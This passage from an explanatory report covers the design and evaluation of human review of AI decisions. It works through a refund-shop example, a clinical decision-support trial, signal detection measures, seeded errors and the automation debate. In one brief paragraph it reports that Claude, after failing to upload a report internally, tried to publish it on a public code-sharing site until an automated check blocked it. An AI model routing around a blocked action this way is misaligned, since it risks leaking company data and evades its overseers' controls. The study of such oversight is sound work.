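The order can also be reversed, so that clinicians decide and a model checks. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied such a system in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built the tool, AI Consult, on GPT-4o. Whenever a clinician finishes a field in the patient's record, such as the diagnosis, the model reviews the record so far. A green mark means no concern. A yellow bell offers advice that the clinician may ignore. A red alert opens a window that she has to acknowledge before going on, though she can still keep her decision.

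An earlier version of the check gave feedback only on request, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. Penda also tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often told the patient the next steps and found it awkward to change them. The team had to adjust the alerts too, because clinicians learned to ignore red ones when there were too many.

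Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits in early 2025. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 of those visits without knowing who had used the tool. The error rates in the last column are approximate and were calculated from the other two columns.

| Type of error | Relative reduction | Visits per error avoided | Error rate without → with the tool |
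|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 31.8% | 11.3 | 28% → 19% |
| Choosing tests | 10.3% | 27.8 | 35% → 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 18.1 | 35% → 29% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 13.9 | 57% → 49% |

In the first month after Penda installed the tool, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which could be chance, and clinicians left red alerts unresolved about as often as colleagues who couldn't see them. Penda then coached its staff and showed clinicians how often they each left alerts unresolved and how they ranked. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert dropped to 20%, compared with 40% among clinicians who couldn't see the alerts. Scoring clinicians this way rewards them for agreeing with the model. Penda had examined the alerts and found them mostly sound, but with a weaker model the same pressure would spread the model's errors.

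The share of visits that triggered a red alert at the first check also fell, from 45% to 35%, so clinicians seem to have learned from the tool. This is the opposite of the deskilling Bainbridge feared, perhaps because they kept making every decision themselves. They may also have learned to write notes that trigger fewer alerts. The physician raters judged only the written records, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, so some of the improvement may be better note-taking. Better note-taking can't explain all of it, because the raters also found fewer wrong prescriptions.

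The typical visit lengthened from 13.0 to 16.4 minutes, or roughly 48 extra minutes of clinician time for each treatment error avoided, though the added time also prevented other errors. Patients did not report significantly better health, but about 60% of them gave no answer at follow-up, and the study was too small to detect a modest effect. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study, co-wrote it and selected the physicians. The study had no group in which the model proposed a diagnosis first, as is usual, so it shows that a model's check can help clinicians, but not that having the clinician go first works better.

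In the third order, the person and the model work separately and someone examines the differences. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) provides some evidence from a very different task, in which 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of research papers from *Nature*-family journals. A human and an AI reviewer made the same point 5.1% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two humans and 20.9% for two AI reviewers. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct. A person and a model can therefore notice different things, and a second model is a worse substitute for a person than it may appear.

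When almost every point differs, somebody has to read them all. Refunds are easier, because a program can compare two amounts. Suppose that the clerk, deciding alone, would get 5% of her 200 requests wrong, that her errors are independent of the model's, and that each decision is either "grant" or "decline". She and the model will then differ on 46 requests and both be wrong on two. If she settles a fifth of the 46 wrongly, about 11 errors will remain in total. Under the earlier assumptions, checking drafts would leave 16 errors and add three by overturning right decisions, for a total of 19. Assuming independence is optimistic, since a confusing letter can mislead both the clerk and the model. But having her decide separately has a good chance of being worth an extra minute per request.

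### Undo, staged release and silence

Reviewers will miss errors whatever order they work in, so it matters whether the shop can still reverse them. When Anthropic grades harmful actions, overwriting a scratch file scores 0 out of 10 and deleting rows from a live database scores 7. Holding payments for one day makes a wrong refund easier to reverse, which would lower its score on such a scale. But someone still has to find the error during the hold, and customers seldom report overpayments. The shop should draw its random audit sample from payments still on hold, so that reviewers can stop wrong payments as well as count them.

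Staged release also limits the damage from a faulty system. Penda ran AI Consult in "shadow mode" for the clinicians without access, logging its alerts but not displaying them, which gave Korom and colleagues a record of what the model would have flagged. The partial release also revealed a fault that testing had missed, which was that the tool became too slow when many clinicians used it at once. The refund shop could log a new model's decisions for two weeks while its clerks kept handling the requests, then let the model act on one request in ten. It would save no labour during those two weeks.

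Approval also needs a time limit, because the clerk may be ill or at lunch, and the design has to specify what happens when the time runs out. Refusing unanswered requests would mean that the customer who was in hospital loses her €5 because the shop is short of staff, but if they are paid automatically, there is no review on the busiest days. The safest default is usually the one that is easiest to reverse, which here means keeping the request open and passing it to someone else.

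An agent must also treat silence as a reason to stop rather than an obstacle to get around. Inside Anthropic, Claude once failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but the automated check stopped it. Auto mode goes back to asking the user about each action after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. The check is also designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. Users who want to take such an action have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

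### How much careful review people can do

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year. The company measured productivity by the number of merged pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they enter the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

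Because the number of developers also grew, the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The average reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to review, and the typical pull request had grown from 35 to 61 changed lines. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

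Human reviewers also commented on a smaller share of pull requests. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. A silent approval can follow a careful reading, but this pattern is what one would expect if people have a fairly fixed capacity for careful review and approve the rest without it.

Developers reversed more merged changes than before, but reversals grew more slowly than pull requests as a whole, so their share fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that neither measure captures undiscovered defects. Reviews also spread knowledge of the code among developers, and counting reversals wouldn't show whether that benefit had been lost. The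 study covers one company with unusually generous access to AI tools, so other firms may see a smaller surge.

The refund shop can work out in advance how many requests its clerks can review. At three minutes each, 200 requests take ten hours, and a careful check of the 40 sampled requests takes another three hours and 20 minutes. Two full-time clerks can manage that, with a combined two hours and 40 minutes left for breaks and phone calls. If the number of requests rises by half, they can't, and without a third clerk the reviews will get shorter even if nobody decides to shorten them.

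### What developers and employers can do

Mitchell and colleagues divide the remedies between the companies that build agents and those that use them. They say builders should add deliberate friction and help users regain their understanding of what the agent is doing, and employers should arrange work so that reviewers stay alert and keep their skills. Their position paper includes no experiments of its own, and the evidence behind the measures varies widely.

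| Measure | In the refund shop | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | The clerk decides before she sees the model's answer | Tested with simulated advice; mixed results with written plans |
| Restored awareness | After an interruption, the screen lists what the agent has done and what is pending | Untested in the studies above |
| Automated checks first | Code or a second model blocks dangerous actions | Tested on agent commands in Claude Code |
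| Planted errors | Known mistakes among the real cases | Used with agent commands to measure reviewers, but not to keep them alert |
| Breaks and rotation | Clerks alternate between reviewing and other work | Mainly research on older automation |
| Unaided practice | Clerks regularly decide requests without the model | An inference from research on lost skills |
| Separate roles | The reviewer has no refund budget to protect | Untested in the studies above |

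Only the automated checks have direct experimental support with agents, and the vendor ran that experiment. But rotation and breaks are easy to try and don't depend on a clerk noticing that she is tired. Mitchell and colleagues also propose watching for signs of failing attention, such as reviews getting shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or a reviewer no longer asking for more information when the stakes rise. They warn that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could turn it into a performance target. A clerk who knows that the shop times her reviews can also make them look longer by leaving the page open.

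### The refund workflow, step by step

For the shop, these choices lead to a fixed workflow in which code sets the order of the steps. The model handles the easier letters alone, while the model and the clerk work separately on the harder ones.

1. Code fetches the order, the delivery date, the warehouse scan and any earlier refunds. If the goods came back unused within 30 days, it grants the refund. The kettle never reaches the model.
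2. The model reads the remaining letters and fills in a form with the number of items affected, the reason for any delay, a proposed decision and the sentence it relied on. For the glasses, it enters one broken glass, a hospital stay and a partial refund. Code confirms that the sentence is in the letter, calculates €5 and rejects impossible answers.
3. Code selects about 200 requests for the clerks, using the estimated risk of an error. Refunds above €50 and proposals to close an account always go to a person. So do the glasses, because paying for them means making an exception to the 30-day limit.
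4. The clerk sees the letter, the order record and the policy, but not the model's proposal. She may ring the customer. Then she enters a decision and an amount.
5. The program compares the two answers. If they agree, the request moves on without another click. If the model had counted six broken glasses, the screen would now show €30 beside her €5, with the sentence the model relied on. She settles the difference and chooses a reason from a short list, whichever answer she keeps. Above €50, the other clerk settles it.
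6. If nobody has answered after four working hours, the request goes to the other clerk, and after a day to the manager. Until someone decides, the shop neither pays nor refuses, and the customer receives a message about the delay.
7. Payments and letters wait until the next working day. The letter waits too, because Penda's clinicians found it hard to take back what they had already told a patient. Meanwhile, the clerks take turns deciding 40 of the requests that neither of them has seen, again without the model's answer. This sample also gives them regular unaided practice.
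8. Code pays the refund, rereads the record to confirm the amount and sends the letter. If the payment fails, it stops and alerts a clerk. The model has no access to the payment system and can't try another route.
9. Each week, the manager reads the cases on which clerk and model differed and corrects the instructions or the rules. Every change, including a new version of the model, first runs in shadow mode and then on one request in ten. If more cases need review than two clerks can read properly, the manager adds a third or lets customers wait longer.

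## Evaluating the person and the model together

The refund workflow relies on assumed figures, such as the 60% catch rate for wrong decisions a clerk sees. The shop has to replace these with measurements. It probably already knows the model's accuracy and the clerks' approval rate, but it can't tell from either whether the review works.

A model's accuracy doesn't measure how many of its mistakes a reviewer will catch. Suppose two models are each wrong on 40 of the 200 requests that go to a clerk. She will stop nearly all of the first model's mistakes if they are like proposing €500 for a €30 box, but she may stop hardly any of the second's if they come from misreading the courier's tracking page. Mitchell and colleagues observe that developers mostly judge agents by speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat oversight as separate from the quality of the system.

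The approval rate does not measure whether the approved proposals were correct. If 40 of 200 proposals are wrong, a clerk who catches 60% of the errors and overturns 2% of the correct proposals changes about 27 decisions and approves the other 173. A colleague who rejected 27 proposals at random would have the same approval rate, but would stop only about five errors and overturn about 22 correct proposals. More than 55 decisions would then be wrong, compared with 40 with no review.

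### What to measure

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. For the shop, that means five outcomes.

| Outcome | How to calculate it | Among the 200 reviewed requests |
|---|---|---|
| Final error rate | Wrong decisions after review ÷ all decisions | 19 of 200 |
| Catch rate | Wrong proposals stopped ÷ all wrong proposals | 24 of 40 |
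| Wrongful overturn rate | Right proposals changed ÷ all right proposals | 3 of 160 |
| Time | Clerk's minutes per request, plus the customer's wait | 3 minutes, plus the wait |
| Severity of what gets through | Total loss from the remaining errors | About $770 a day |

The final error rate matters most to customers, and the shop should calculate it for all 1,000 requests. Including the ten errors among the 800 requests the clerk never sees, the total is about 29 errors a day, compared with 50 without review. To decide what to fix, the manager also needs the other rates, which show whether the remaining errors come from missed mistakes or wrongful overturns.

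The catch rate can also overstate how well the clerk and the model perform together. If the model proposes €30 for the broken glass and the clerk changes it to €10, she has caught an error, but the customer is due €5 and still gets twice that. The final error rate counts this case as an error.

An evaluation should measure the severity of errors separately from their number, because a few errors can account for most of the loss. Suppose 39 of the 40 wrong proposals would cost $40 each and one would cost $10,000. A clerk who catches 24 but misses the expensive one leaves losses of $10,600. A clerk who catches only 12, including the expensive one, leaves losses of $1,120.

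### Catching more errors by refusing more

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to human review. Psychologists use this theory for tasks such as spotting a faint light. On this view, each proposal makes the clerk suspicious to some degree. Wrong proposals make her more suspicious on average, but some right ones look odd and some wrong ones look normal. She overturns a proposal when her suspicion passes a threshold.

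The theory separates how well she tells wrong proposals from right ones (her sensitivity) from how readily she overturns either (her response bias). If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of proposal, the distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, measures her sensitivity:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(wrongful overturn rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. It gives 0.25 for 60% and −2.05 for 2%, so the clerk's d′ is about 2.3. The colleague who refuses at random has a d′ of 0.

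A clerk can move her threshold without getting any better at judging. All four rows below have a d′ of 2.3.

| Catch rate | Wrongful overturn rate | Errors missed | Right decisions overturned | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.5% | 24 | 1 | 25 |
| 60% | 2% | 16 | 3 | 19 |
| 80% | 7% | 8 | 11 | 19 |
| 90% | 15% | 4 | 24 | 28 |

If the manager pays a bonus for the catch rate, the clerk can earn it by refusing more refunds, but more customers get a wrong decision at a 90% catch rate than at 60%. The higher rate may still be worthwhile if the model's errors send money to fraudsters and the clerk's only delay a refund. A clerk with better judgement might catch 80% of the model's errors while still overturning only 2% of its correct decisions, which would give a d′ of about 2.9 and leave 11 wrong decisions.

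A new screen design can raise accuracy without measurably helping people tell right advice from wrong. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of cases people handled correctly by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But their effect on how often people accepted advice didn't differ measurably between right and wrong advice. People overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them. Explanations made people more willing to accept advice, which raises accuracy whenever most of the advice is right.

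If sensitivity is low, Gaube and colleagues suggest asking whether the reviewer has the right information, notices it, and interprets it correctly. A clerk who sees only the model's summary needs to see the letter. If the letter is on the screen but she overlooks the hospital stay, the cause may be the layout or her workload. If she reads about the stay but doesn't know that the shop makes exceptions, she needs training.

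Calculating d′ requires both rates, so Anthropic's test with 1,053 people can't provide it. Small errors in a low overturn rate can also change d′ considerably. If the clerk's true rate were 1% instead of 2%, a difference of fewer than two requests a day, her d′ would be 2.6. The two bell curves also don't fit well for a clerk who catches every wrong amount but no misread tracking pages, so the shop should report both rates for each type of error alongside d′.

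### Giving way and standing firm

A reviewer who approves a right proposal may have checked it, or she may approve everything. To separate the two, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have people decide first, then see the advice, then decide again. They ignore the cases in which person and model agreed from the start and calculate two shares from the others:

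- Relative AI reliance: when the person was wrong and the model right, how often she changed to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: when the person was right and the model wrong, how often she kept the right answer.

This fits the shop's workflow, where the clerk decides before she sees the model's answer. On the earlier assumptions, the two disagree on 46 of 200 requests, and the clerk is right in 38 of these. Suppose she keeps her answer in 34 of the 38 cases and accepts the model's correction in three of the other eight. Her self-reliance is then 89% and her AI reliance 38%. Another clerk might keep 30 of 38 right answers and accept seven of eight corrections, for 79% and 88%. Both make nine mistakes, but the manager would want the first clerk to take disagreement more seriously and the second to give way less easily.

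Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 199 people who had to spot fake hotel reviews. The model was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers chose 16 reviews for the study so that half of its advice was wrong. When the model gave no explanation, AI reliance was 29.6% and self-reliance was 71.9%. When it highlighted the words behind its advice, AI reliance rose to 38.9%, a borderline significant increase, and self-reliance stayed about the same at 69.5%.

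These people showed high self-reliance, even though they were right only about 55% of the time without advice. Assuming their errors were independent of the model's, if they had behaved the same way with advice that was right 86% of the time, those who saw explanations would have been right about 67% of the time, compared with 86% if they had accepted all the advice.

AI reliance and self-reliance can also move in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples raised AI reliance compared with explanations that listed important features, but lowered self-reliance compared with no explanation. An organization that reported only AI reliance would have recorded an improvement and missed the drop in self-reliance.

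*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found little agreement on what to measure. Eight studies measured how often people agreed with the AI, and eight measured how often they switched to its answer. These rates don't show whether people were right to agree or switch, and neither do ratings of trust. Twenty of the 22 studies tested novices, so their results may not apply to experienced workers.

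Measuring reliance this way can also change it, because deciding first encourages people to think. A clerk who normally just clicks "approve" may do better in the test than in her daily work.

### What to compare the pair with

Even if the clerk scores well, the shop needs a four-arm trial to find out whether it should pair her with a model.

| Arm | In the shop | What comparing it with the pair shows |
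|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Clerks decide without the model | Whether the model helps the clerks |
| Model alone | The model decides without review | Whether the clerks improve the result |
| Existing rules | The date rule handles clear cases, and clerks the rest | Whether the shop needs a model at all |
| Person and model | The reviewed workflow | – |

Leaving out one of the three conditions (person alone, model alone, or both together) can reverse an evaluation's conclusion. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that used the same interface for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the model, but the model alone was right 73% of the time, so the combination would look best only if the model had not been tested alone. In identifying birds, the model alone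 was also right 73% of the time, but people alone reached 81% and the two together 90%.

Shadow mode supplies the model-only arm, and code can apply the existing rules to the same requests, so neither arm takes clerks' time. The shop should randomly assign requests to the arms that do involve clerks, because comparing last winter's clerks with this summer's workflow would also measure the effect of Christmas returns. Whoever judges the final decisions should not know which arm produced them.

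The four arms can differ in cost and speed as well as accuracy. If the model alone makes 50 errors a day and the reviewed workflow makes 29, the manager has to decide whether avoiding 21 errors a day is worth the clerks' wages and the customers' longer wait.

### What hundreds of experiments found

The 2024 paper by Vaccaro and colleagues is the main synthesis of such comparisons. It covers 106 experiments, published in 74 papers between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To put accuracy, speed and quality ratings on the same scale, the paper expresses each of the 370 results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

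On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Compared with the better of the two, the combination did worse in tasks that required a choice between fixed options (g = −0.27) and better in tasks that required people to create something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The gain in creation tasks could be due to chance, since it is based on only 34 results, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Refund decisions are choices between fixed options, while writing the letter to the customer is a creation task.

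People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. This supports having clerks handle the hospital letters and code check the dates.

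However, comparing the pair with the better partner is slightly harsh. When two partners are about equally good, the higher of their measured scores partly reflects luck, so it overstates what that partner can do. The result also shows only that pairing usually fails to beat the better partner alone, and organizations don't always know in advance which partner that will be.

Most of these systems were not generative. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) provide a newer synthesis that covers only generative AI. AI agents compile it and update it as papers appear. As of 26 October 2026, it contained 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). The latter estimate comes from 54 experiments, because only about one in eight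 tested the AI alone. Without eight outliers, it shrinks to −0.20 but remains statistically significant.

The broad pattern has held as the technology has changed. The newer synthesis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it probably still lags behind the latest models. Its experiments also differ so much that the average can't predict the result for a refund desk. Experiments that divided a task between a person and an AI had better results than those that used other arrangements, but they may have differed in other ways too.

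One objection is that the experiments gave people little chance to improve. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined all 74 papers in the first synthesis and found that most studies lacked features that help people learn, such as feedback on whether their decisions were right. Studies with this feedback showed somewhat better combined results, though the evidence is tentative. A clerk who works with the same model for a year could learn its weaknesses if someone tells her which of her decisions were wrong.

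### Planting known errors

The shop can find wrongful overturns fairly easily, because a manager can recheck the 27 or so decisions the clerk changes each day. The errors she misses are harder to find because they are among the 173 proposals she approves. Seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among real cases, reveal some of these misses. They can also give her the feedback that most experiments lacked.

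Airport security has used this method for many years under the name threat image projection. While a screener checks X-ray images of passengers' bags, the software occasionally adds a fake weapon to one of the images. The screener has to flag it, and the software records whether she does and then reveals that the weapon was fake. The method measures whether she notices a threat, but not how well she would search a bag that really contained one.

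In the shop, code could take a past request whose correct refund was €5, change the customer's name and present €30 as the model's proposal. The letter and the order record still agree, so the clerk can find the error by reading them. In the workflow where she decides before seeing the model's proposal, the planted error also shows whether she keeps a correct answer when the model contradicts her.

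The number of seeds depends on how precise the estimate has to be. For a catch rate c and a margin of error m, at 95% confidence, the shop needs

n = 1.96² × c(1 − c) / m²

Estimating a catch rate of 60% to within ten percentage points takes about 92 seeds, or 46 days at two seeds a day. Estimating it to within five points takes about 369 seeds, or half a year. If two clerks share the seeds equally, each has seen only 46 after 46 days, so each clerk's own rate is uncertain by about 14 points either way.

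Comparing two designs takes even longer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70%, the shop needs roughly 350 seeds for each design, so one comparison takes almost a year. Companies with more reviewers can do this much faster. The wrongful overturn rate is easier to measure because correct proposals are common. The shop can estimate a 2% rate to within one percentage point from about 750 of them, or five days' work.

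Langer, Lazar and Baum, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a similar choice for regulators between simple checklists that may not work and experiments that take a lot of resources. A checklist can confirm that the clerk has a "refuse" button, but finding out whether she uses it when she should requires something like the 92 seeds.

#### Making seeds realistic

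If the manager invents the errors, he will include only those he thinks of, such as a refund ten times too high. The shop should instead reuse errors the model has made, in roughly the proportions in which they occur. Even then, the measured catch rate will probably be too high, because the seeded errors will include only kinds that somebody has noticed before.

Clerks will soon recognise the seeds if a small detail, such as an old order number, appears in every one. Clerks may also ring customers about doubtful cases, and a call about a refund settled last year will puzzle the customer. To prevent this, the program could show the clerk that the case is a seed when she opens the phone number, and record that she had become suspicious.

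Seeds also make errors more common. Adding two to 40 real errors hardly matters, but if a better model made only one error a day in the clerk's cases, two seeds would triple the number. She might then watch more closely, and the shop would overestimate her normal catch rate. The extra attention may be welcome, but it lasts only as long as the seeds continue.

#### Keeping the clerks' trust

Clerks who discover a secret test may reasonably feel that the manager is trying to trap them. The shop should tell them beforehand that it plants errors and why, without saying when, and reveal each planted error as soon as the clerk has decided on it. It should use the results mainly to improve the screen, the workload and the training. If missing a planted error costs a clerk her bonus, she has a reason to refuse more proposals and to warn her colleague when she spots one.

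#### Keeping seeds harmless

The payment code should check every request against a list of seeds hidden from both the clerk and the model, and refuse any match, because a seed must never become a payment. The one-day hold gives the shop a second chance to catch any seed that gets through. For an agent's commands, the safest method is to change only the displayed text, as Anthropic did. If a seed temporarily replaces a live request, the shop has to return that request to the queue, or the customer will never get an answer. The shop also has to keep seeds out of its error statistics and its router's training data.

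### What a run without failures proves

Each stage of a new model's release is also a test. Before each one, the shop should write down which results would stop the release, such as a higher final error rate than under the existing rules, or a single payment above €500 to the wrong person. If the shop decides afterwards, it will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

A stage without any serious failure is more reassuring the more cases it includes. If each case has a probability p of serious failure, the chance of n cases without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence, about 3/n. (At 90% confidence it is 2.3/n, which is why 230 clean checks supported a limit of 1%.) After one failure in n cases, the 95% limit rises to about 4.7/n.

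The shop may count only cases that someone has checked toward n. Two weeks of shadow mode produce 14,000 decisions, but at 40 checks a day, only 560 count. If none of them contains a serious failure, the true rate could still be about 0.5%, or five a day. To rule out a rate of more than one a day, the shop needs 3,000 checks without a serious failure, which takes 75 days at that pace. Even then, a thousand checked cases involving kettles provide little evidence about how the system handles hotel furniture.

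Finding no errors in a small sample is weak evidence that errors are rare. In the audit reported in *AutoAnalysis*, a second AI model checked the figures the system had extracted from 30 papers and found no incorrect mean, standard deviation or sample size. By the 3/n rule, up to about 10% of similar papers could still contain such an error, even if the auditing model never misses one.

Testing alone can't show that a system meets a target for very rare disasters. Rabanser and colleagues cite the American aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that directly would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophe.

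### Testing again after a change

The limit of 3/n applies only to the system that produced the n cases. When the shop installs a new version of the model, n goes back to zero, and the old results are at most a reason to hope the new version will do well. The shop also needs to retest the clerk's catch rate, even if she hasn't changed. If the old model's errors were mostly absurd amounts and the new model's are plausible misreadings, her catch rate will fall even as the model's accuracy improves.

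The shop can build a test set from its daily audits, which yield 1,000 past requests with known answers in 25 days. It should add difficult cases from the clerks' queue. It can then run the old and new models on the set several times each, to see whether the answers are stable, and read only the requests on which the two models differ.

Suppose the old and new models differ on 60 requests, with the new model right on 35 and the old one right on 25. The net gain of ten could easily be chance, but the shop should still examine the 25 new errors. If most involve one type of request that the shop used to leave unreviewed, the clerks have to start reviewing that type before the new model goes live. The seeded errors used to test the clerks should then include errors of this type.

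Other changes need a smaller test. A new screen can alter the clerk's catch rate but not the model's accuracy, so new seeds are enough. A new product range or refund policy can affect both. Performance can also drift as customers write different letters or clerks grow used to the model, so the shop should continue the two seeds and 40 checks a day after the launch. If the provider can replace the model without notice, the shop may unknowingly run an untested version. The shop should therefore insist on a version that stays fixed until it has finished testing the next one.

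## Tool or replacement for the worker

With enough tests, the shop can find out whether its refund workflow makes fewer mistakes than the clerks did alone. The tests can't show whether the model is a tool for the clerks or a replacement for them, because people mean at least four different things by those words:

- Who starts the work. A tool lies idle until somebody picks it up.
- Who decides. A person with a tool still chooses the outcome.
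- Who answers for the result. If a customer complains, somebody has to put things right.
- How many people the employer needs. A replacement costs somebody a job.

Suppose ten clerks used to decide all 1,000 requests by hand, and the shop is considering three ways of using a model.

| | Chat window for each clerk | Refund workflow | Agent without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the work | The clerk, when she wants advice | Code, when a request arrives | Code, when a request arrives |
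| Who decides | The clerk | A rule, the model or a clerk | The agent |
| Who answers for the result | The clerk and the shop | The shop, and the clerks for their own decisions | The shop |
| Clerks needed for refunds | Five, if each works twice as fast | Two | None |

The chat window is a tool in the first three senses, yet five clerks could lose their jobs because of it. The agent takes over every decision, but none of the ten clerks becomes unemployed if the shop moves them all to a new service advising customers on kitchens.

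The third row changes least, because a company can't easily pass responsibility to software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal heard a case in which Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. Inside a company, though, the blame may still fall on a reviewer who could not have prevented the mistake.

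### The case for keeping AI a tool

In "The Turing Trap" (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that aiming to replace people with machines is a mistake, even if it is possible. Automation substitutes a machine for a worker, while augmentation lets people do things they couldn't do before. He expects augmentation to create far more value. He imagines inventors in ancient Greece automating every task of their time, such as making pottery and repairing carts. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure but no modern medicine, because nobody was doing that work yet.

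Brynjolfsson also argues that workers can insist on a share of what they produce when their employer can't do without them. If machines can do everything they do, they lose that bargaining position, and wealth and political influence pass to whoever controls the machines. The workers are then trapped, because they lack the power to change the arrangement. He thinks engineers, managers and governments all have excessive incentives to automate. For example, the United States taxes labour more heavily than capital.

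The Greek example works only if the machines are limited to a fixed list of tasks. A machine that could also do medical research would itself add tasks to the list. The argument about power doesn't depend on a fixed list, and it becomes more pressing as machines improve.

In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues, describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They expect it to spread over decades because organizations have to change around it. Factories took similarly long to benefit from electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that people's work will increasingly consist of controlling AI, including specifying tasks and monitoring results. They expect businesses to have an incentive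 to control AI, since poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be good business, and they want regulation to strengthen that incentive.

The two clerks in the refund workflow fit this prediction well. Their eight former colleagues, however, have to find other work.

### The case for full automation

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil founded Mechanize in 2025 to bring about the full automation of work. The company builds simulated workplaces in which AI developers can train and test agents. In "The future of AI is already written" (2025), its founders argue that people have much less choice about technology than they think. They note that separate inventors often arrive at the same invention at about the same time, which they take to suggest that the next steps depend on what is possible and profitable. They also argue that a company or country that limits itself to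 augmenting workers will lose out to competitors that automate, so augmentation is only a stage on the way to full automation.

They also welcome the result. If machines did all the work, output could grow enormously, and people could live on investments or government payments instead of wages. They don't claim that current models can do this, and Besiroglu and Erdil have argued that full automation is probably decades away. That is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's timescale than Besiroglu and Erdil's goal would suggest.

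Mechanize's founders have a financial interest in calling full automation inevitable because their company profits if developers pursue it. Cases where people independently invented the same thing at about the same time show that a discovery is hard to prevent, but they don't show that governments can't restrict its use. California's new law requires a person to take part in some dismissal decisions, even if software could make them more cheaply. Payments from investments or the state would reach everyone only if the people who control the machines agreed to share, and Brynjolfsson doubts they would.

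Whether AI replaces workers depends largely on whether it can also do the job of controlling AI. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the automated check stopped far more of them than the human testers did, which supports Mechanize's position on this point. But people had decided what the check should block. Similarly, a shop could automate refund reviews and still need someone to decide whether a hospital stay excuses a late complaint.

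### What follows from unreliability

The model's unpredictable errors, the common argument for the tool view, are not enough to rule out replacement, because people make errors too. Suppose the ten clerks get 4% of refunds wrong and the model gets 5% wrong. At $40 per error, the model's ten extra mistakes cost $400 a day. Ten clerks at $30 an hour cost $2,400 for an eight-hour day. Replacing them would save the shop $2,000 a day, minus the cost of the model, even though the model is less accurate. If each error cost $10,000, the extra mistakes would cost $100,000 a day and the shop would keep its clerks.

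A model and a clerk with the same error rate wouldn't be interchangeable. Ten clerks rarely make the same mistake on the same day, while a model may repeat one with every customer. A puzzled clerk may also ask a colleague. These are reasons to supervise the model more closely than the clerk, but they don't show that the model can't replace the clerk.

Reliability may also improve, since even gains as small as those Rabanser and colleagues measured add up over time. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) used more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers to study AI on over 6,000 text-based work tasks. It found that performance mostly improved continuously across a broad range of tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps on narrow groups of them. If that continues, a model that needs a reviewer for most letters today may later need one for only a few, and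 anyone who calls it a tool because of its errors would then have to reconsider.

Even a model that never made a mistake would mainly change who decides, since it still couldn't pay compensation or appear in court. Reliability also doesn't determine whether something is a tool or a replacement. The date rule is the most reliable component of the refund workflow, and it has completely replaced the clerks for kettle refunds, but a spreadsheet is just as reliable and people call it a tool.

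### What models finish by themselves

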